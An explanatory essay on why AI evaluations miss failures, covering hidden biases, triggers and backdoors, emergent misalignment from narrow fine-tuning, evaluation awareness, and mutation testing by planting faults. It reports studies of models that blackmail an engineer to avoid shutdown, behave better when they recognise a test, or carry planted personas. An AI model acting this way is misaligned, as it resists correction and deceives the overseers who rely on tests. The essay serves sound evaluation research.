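The researchers also tested ways to detect errors without an answer key. One method measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Across four models, its AUC was 0.82–0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36–0.54 for self-consistent ones, where guessing scores 0.5. This failure almost follows from the definition, because self-consistent errors are those on which the sampled answers don't differ. Other methods also did worse, which is more informative. When the researchers asked each model whether its own answer was true, the AUC fell from 0.67–0.85 for inconsistent errors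 to 0.53–0.75 for self-consistent ones.

Comparing answers with a second model's can help. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Errors overlapped much more on Colombian law, where models that missed a question usually chose the same wrong option. The difference may partly reflect how the tests were set up, because multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong options, and Tan and colleagues counted an error as shared only if the second model also repeated it in every sample.

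Testing the chatbot on a few questions with known answers is a more reliable remedy. If it gives the same answer to 200 rewordings of a question, a pharmacist has to check only one to learn whether all 200 are wrong.

### When every neighbor has the same setting

An evaluator who changes one fact in a prompt keeps the rest fixed, and a failure may depend on the fixed part. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found an example in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, where they had models decide whether to interview job applicants. They varied the name on each resume to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt also warned the model against bias, in one of four wordings.

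With a plain prompt like those in earlier studies, the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

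These figures are net differences in one direction, so random sensitivity to names would mostly cancel out. Neutralizing the open models' internal representations of race and gender also reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, which supports the view that race and gender caused them.

Testing more names or resumes with the plain prompt wouldn't have revealed the bias, because it appeared only with the added context. It would also have been hard to guess which context mattered. When the commercial models had to reason before deciding, Meta's details no longer produced a measurable bias, but the bias returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the bias either. On 63 resumes, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's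 apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Sometimes an evaluator can find a missed failure by varying something new. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop and changed only the company the user was thinking of investing in. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly didn't disclose this influence. Anthropic's published assessments of recent Claude models had reported high honesty overall, based on tests that didn't capture this kind of bias.

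A hidden trigger is an extreme case of the same problem. The model behaves normally unless the input has a particular feature, such as a word or a format, that it learned to associate with different behavior. If no neighbor has that feature, they can all pass, but the upper bound on the failure rate calculated from zero failures doesn't apply to inputs that have it. An attacker can plant a trigger, but triggers also arise by accident. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that both frontier and open models often tie their behavior to incidental features of their training data.

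### Connections that people don't expect

Inputs can be related by the task, by people's expectations or by the model's own processing, and the last can differ greatly from the other two. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw without warning about it. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions and said that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions unrelated to coding, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The figure for GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

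An evaluator who tested the model trained on insecure code only on variations of coding tasks would have found the insecure code but missed the misalignment elsewhere. Asking experts what else to test might not have helped, since *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict it. The paper's explanation is that a model can learn the narrow behavior alone, but broad misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution.

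In control experiments, training on secure code didn't produce broad misalignment. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that broad misalignment depends on the apparent intent behind the answers, not just their content.

#### Misalignment that standard questions miss

A follow-up by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), *Conditional misalignment*, found that one of these controls was less reassuring than it seemed. They trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom version of the data and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they presented the same questions as material for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

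They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which others had proposed as a remedy. They then asked the standard questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to format the answer as a string in the programming language Python. The table shows how many answers were misaligned:

| Model | Insecure code in the training mix | Normal format | Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
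| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Mixing in good examples mostly confined the misalignment to prompts that resembled the bad examples. An evaluator who tested only prompts in the normal format might have concluded that the remedy worked.

The connection can also depend on subject matter. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were harmful, and all the harmful ones were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. The exact rate is uncertain because it comes from only a handful of misaligned answers, with 100 answers sampled per question. Still, an edit that looks irrelevant to a person can change the model's answers.

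*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a 2025 paper co-written by Betley, showed that training on harmless answers can also make a model broadly misaligned. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the training data included 3,000 ordinary examples, plus 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. Only those 90 questions used an unusual format. The trained GPT-4.1 normally behaved well and identified itself as ChatGPT, but when a prompt used the unusual format, it took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

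Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" during training, so that the persona would seem to be a response to the instruction. Seven of the ten models trained this way called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of their answers when tested in the unusual format without the instruction, compared with 31% for models trained without the instruction. But when the researchers restored the instruction, the rate was close to 100%. The rate was also substantial when they told the models never to adopt an unexpected character, though results varied widely between training runs. An evaluator who chose neighbors by meaning would expect these two instructions to have opposite effects, because they have opposite meanings despite using nearly the same words.

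#### How robust and predictable the effect is

Later studies raise doubts about the effect's size and cause. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it more brittle than earlier work implied. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure it almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 13 sets of training data. It notes that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cutoff and the questions. Susceptibility varied widely and had no clear relationship to model size, although Betley and colleagues had found the effect clearest in more capable models. Narrow training can change behavior far from its subject, but a rate such as 20% describes one model on one set of questions.

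Some evidence suggests that evaluators could predict where the change will appear. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on a question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that when researchers trained a whole model to show a persona, the persona's rate in other domains often had a regular relationship to its rate in the training domain. These methods could help evaluators choose questions they would otherwise overlook. But evaluators need access to the model's internals to read activations, and they have to measure the relationship between domains before they can use it to predict.

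### Tests that the model has trained on

When a test reveals a failure, the easiest way to fix it is to train the model on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects a test. Its main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests.

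The researchers generated many similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that avoided the misconduct. They also tried a different kind of training data, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice:

| Training data | Approximate size in tokens | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
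| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but the two models differed on a separate, broader automated audit. Training on similar dilemmas didn't reduce misbehavior there, while the model trained to give advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behavior. Without the audit, the only reason to prefer the advice data would have been its smaller size.

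Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never chose blackmail there. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on such dilemmas. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models also differ in other ways.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test's neighborhood can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. After such training, a low misalignment score may mean that the model has learned the principle or only that it recognizes the type of case. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that models given identical fine-tuning on good behavior could still generalize to different values, depending on documents they had trained on beforehand.

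### Neighbors that all look like tests

A model may recognize all of an evaluator's questions as tests, however varied they are, and behave better than it does in ordinary use. Evaluators call this recognition evaluation awareness and usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions being tested.

Counting how often a model spontaneously mentions being tested can mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. An evaluator who relied on spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model noticed tests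 less often.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for internal signs that six open models recognize when they are being tested. From each model's activations, the researchers could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which responses did. Some of that signal may reflect other differences between benchmark questions and real chats.

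To check such methods, Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, but not to mention this in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activations, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear. The model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU but to only 5.0% of its answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench, so exam questions were much easier for it to recognize as tests than harmful requests were.

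Reasoning may make models more likely to recognize that they are being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of three models and found awareness 9.3 to 30.8 percentage points higher in the reasoning versions. More realistic details can reduce this awareness, as they did in Petri, but *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some may be unavoidable, because many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use.

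Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. Donnelly and colleagues describe experiments in which strengthening or weakening this awareness changed safety-related behavior, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. They also describe work in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most a small effect on open reasoning models' answers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Anthropic that suppressed stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, after which the model was sometimes more likely to misbehave. These findings are compatible if the effect depends on the model and the situation, but then evaluators can't apply a standard correction to the scores. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment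 of a frontier model because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

### Replies to these objections

Every test has a limited scope, which is harmless if the evaluator states the limit and keeps the claim within it. No evaluator could define a neighborhood that settles every case, because the distance measure would have to encode the correct answer to each one. Karvonen and Marks's results with plain prompts support the claim that the models showed little bias when given a resume and a short instruction, but not the broader claim that the models are fair in hiring. A useful statement of scope therefore lists what stayed fixed, including the format, the surrounding context and the model's settings, as well as what varied.

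Evaluators can also combine relations that fail in different ways. The pharmacy could reword its question, remove warfarin from the message to see whether the warning disappears, place the question in a long conversation, and have a pharmacist check some answers. These checks still can't reveal connections that nobody thinks to test, such as the one between insecure code and violent advice. Broad audits on unrelated subjects are more likely to find them, but they must sample from a vast range of inputs.

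A third reply is to keep one kind of relation out of training and use it only for testing. The audit in *Teaching Claude Why* served this purpose. The held-back tests must differ in kind from the training data, because new examples of a familiar dilemma would show only that the model had learned that type of dilemma. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes an earlier experiment in which safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests, but the model still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

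Holding tests back also becomes less effective with use. If developers try 20 training methods and keep the one that scores best on the held-back tests, they have partly fitted the model to those tests, even though it never trained on them.

### Planting a fault to check the tests

An evaluator can find out whether a set of tests would detect a particular failure by creating that failure deliberately. Software engineers call this mutation testing. They make many copies of a program, each with one small fault, and run the same tests on every copy. Each faulty copy is a mutant, and the tests kill a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The score is

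mutation score = (mutants killed) / (valid, distinct mutants).

Suppose a shop's program gives free delivery on orders above $50, and a tester tries orders of $40 and $60. Together, these two tests run every line. A mutant of the program changes "above $50" to "$50 or more". Both tests still pass, so the tester learns that the set needs an order of exactly $50.

Running every line of code is a weak standard for tests. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compared tests that ten language model configurations wrote for 100 pieces of software, using four prompts. Code coverage was close to its maximum for every combination of configuration and prompt, so it couldn't distinguish good prompts from bad ones. The study therefore compared mutation scores, which the choice of model affected about 3.9 times as much as the choice of prompt.

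Researchers can create a chosen fault in a language model by instructing or training it to misbehave, though not by changing one line of it. Gupta and colleagues used instructions to check Bloom, which detected nine of ten planted behaviors. Kaplan instead trained two small open models on medical advice, and controlled the strength of the fault by varying the share of harmful advice from none to all. He then gave the models 35 harmful requests and 60 questions about self-interest and acceptance of oversight, with each question asked in six paraphrases. To measure the noise, he compared two samples from the same model and found no difference, as expected.

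Llama 3.1 8B's answers got worse as the share of harmful advice in its training data grew. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, gave answers indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%, though its internal activations shifted steadily as the share grew. When Kaplan switched off its reasoning and asked again, its answers also got steadily worse. The paraphrases had missed the fault because they changed only the wording, and the failure depended on whether reasoning was switched on. If Kaplan had not known how much of the training data was harmful, he might have concluded that the training had done no harm.

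Planted faults can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose a set of tests finds 8 of 10 planted faults and 20 real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the 20 are about 80% of the real faults, so about 5 of 25 are still undiscovered. That assumption is often doubtful. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) stresses that only mutants (planted faults) resembling real bugs show much about how well tests find real faults.

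A fault that researchers deliberately train into a language model may be unusually easy to detect. In the experiments on insecure code, the standard questions detected the misalignment in models trained on insecure code alone, but mostly missed it when the training data also included ordinary conversations. An evaluator who tested the questions only on models trained on insecure code alone would have thought they worked. Also testing them on models trained on the mixed data would have exposed the gap, and mixed data is closer to real training, where bad examples usually appear among good ones.
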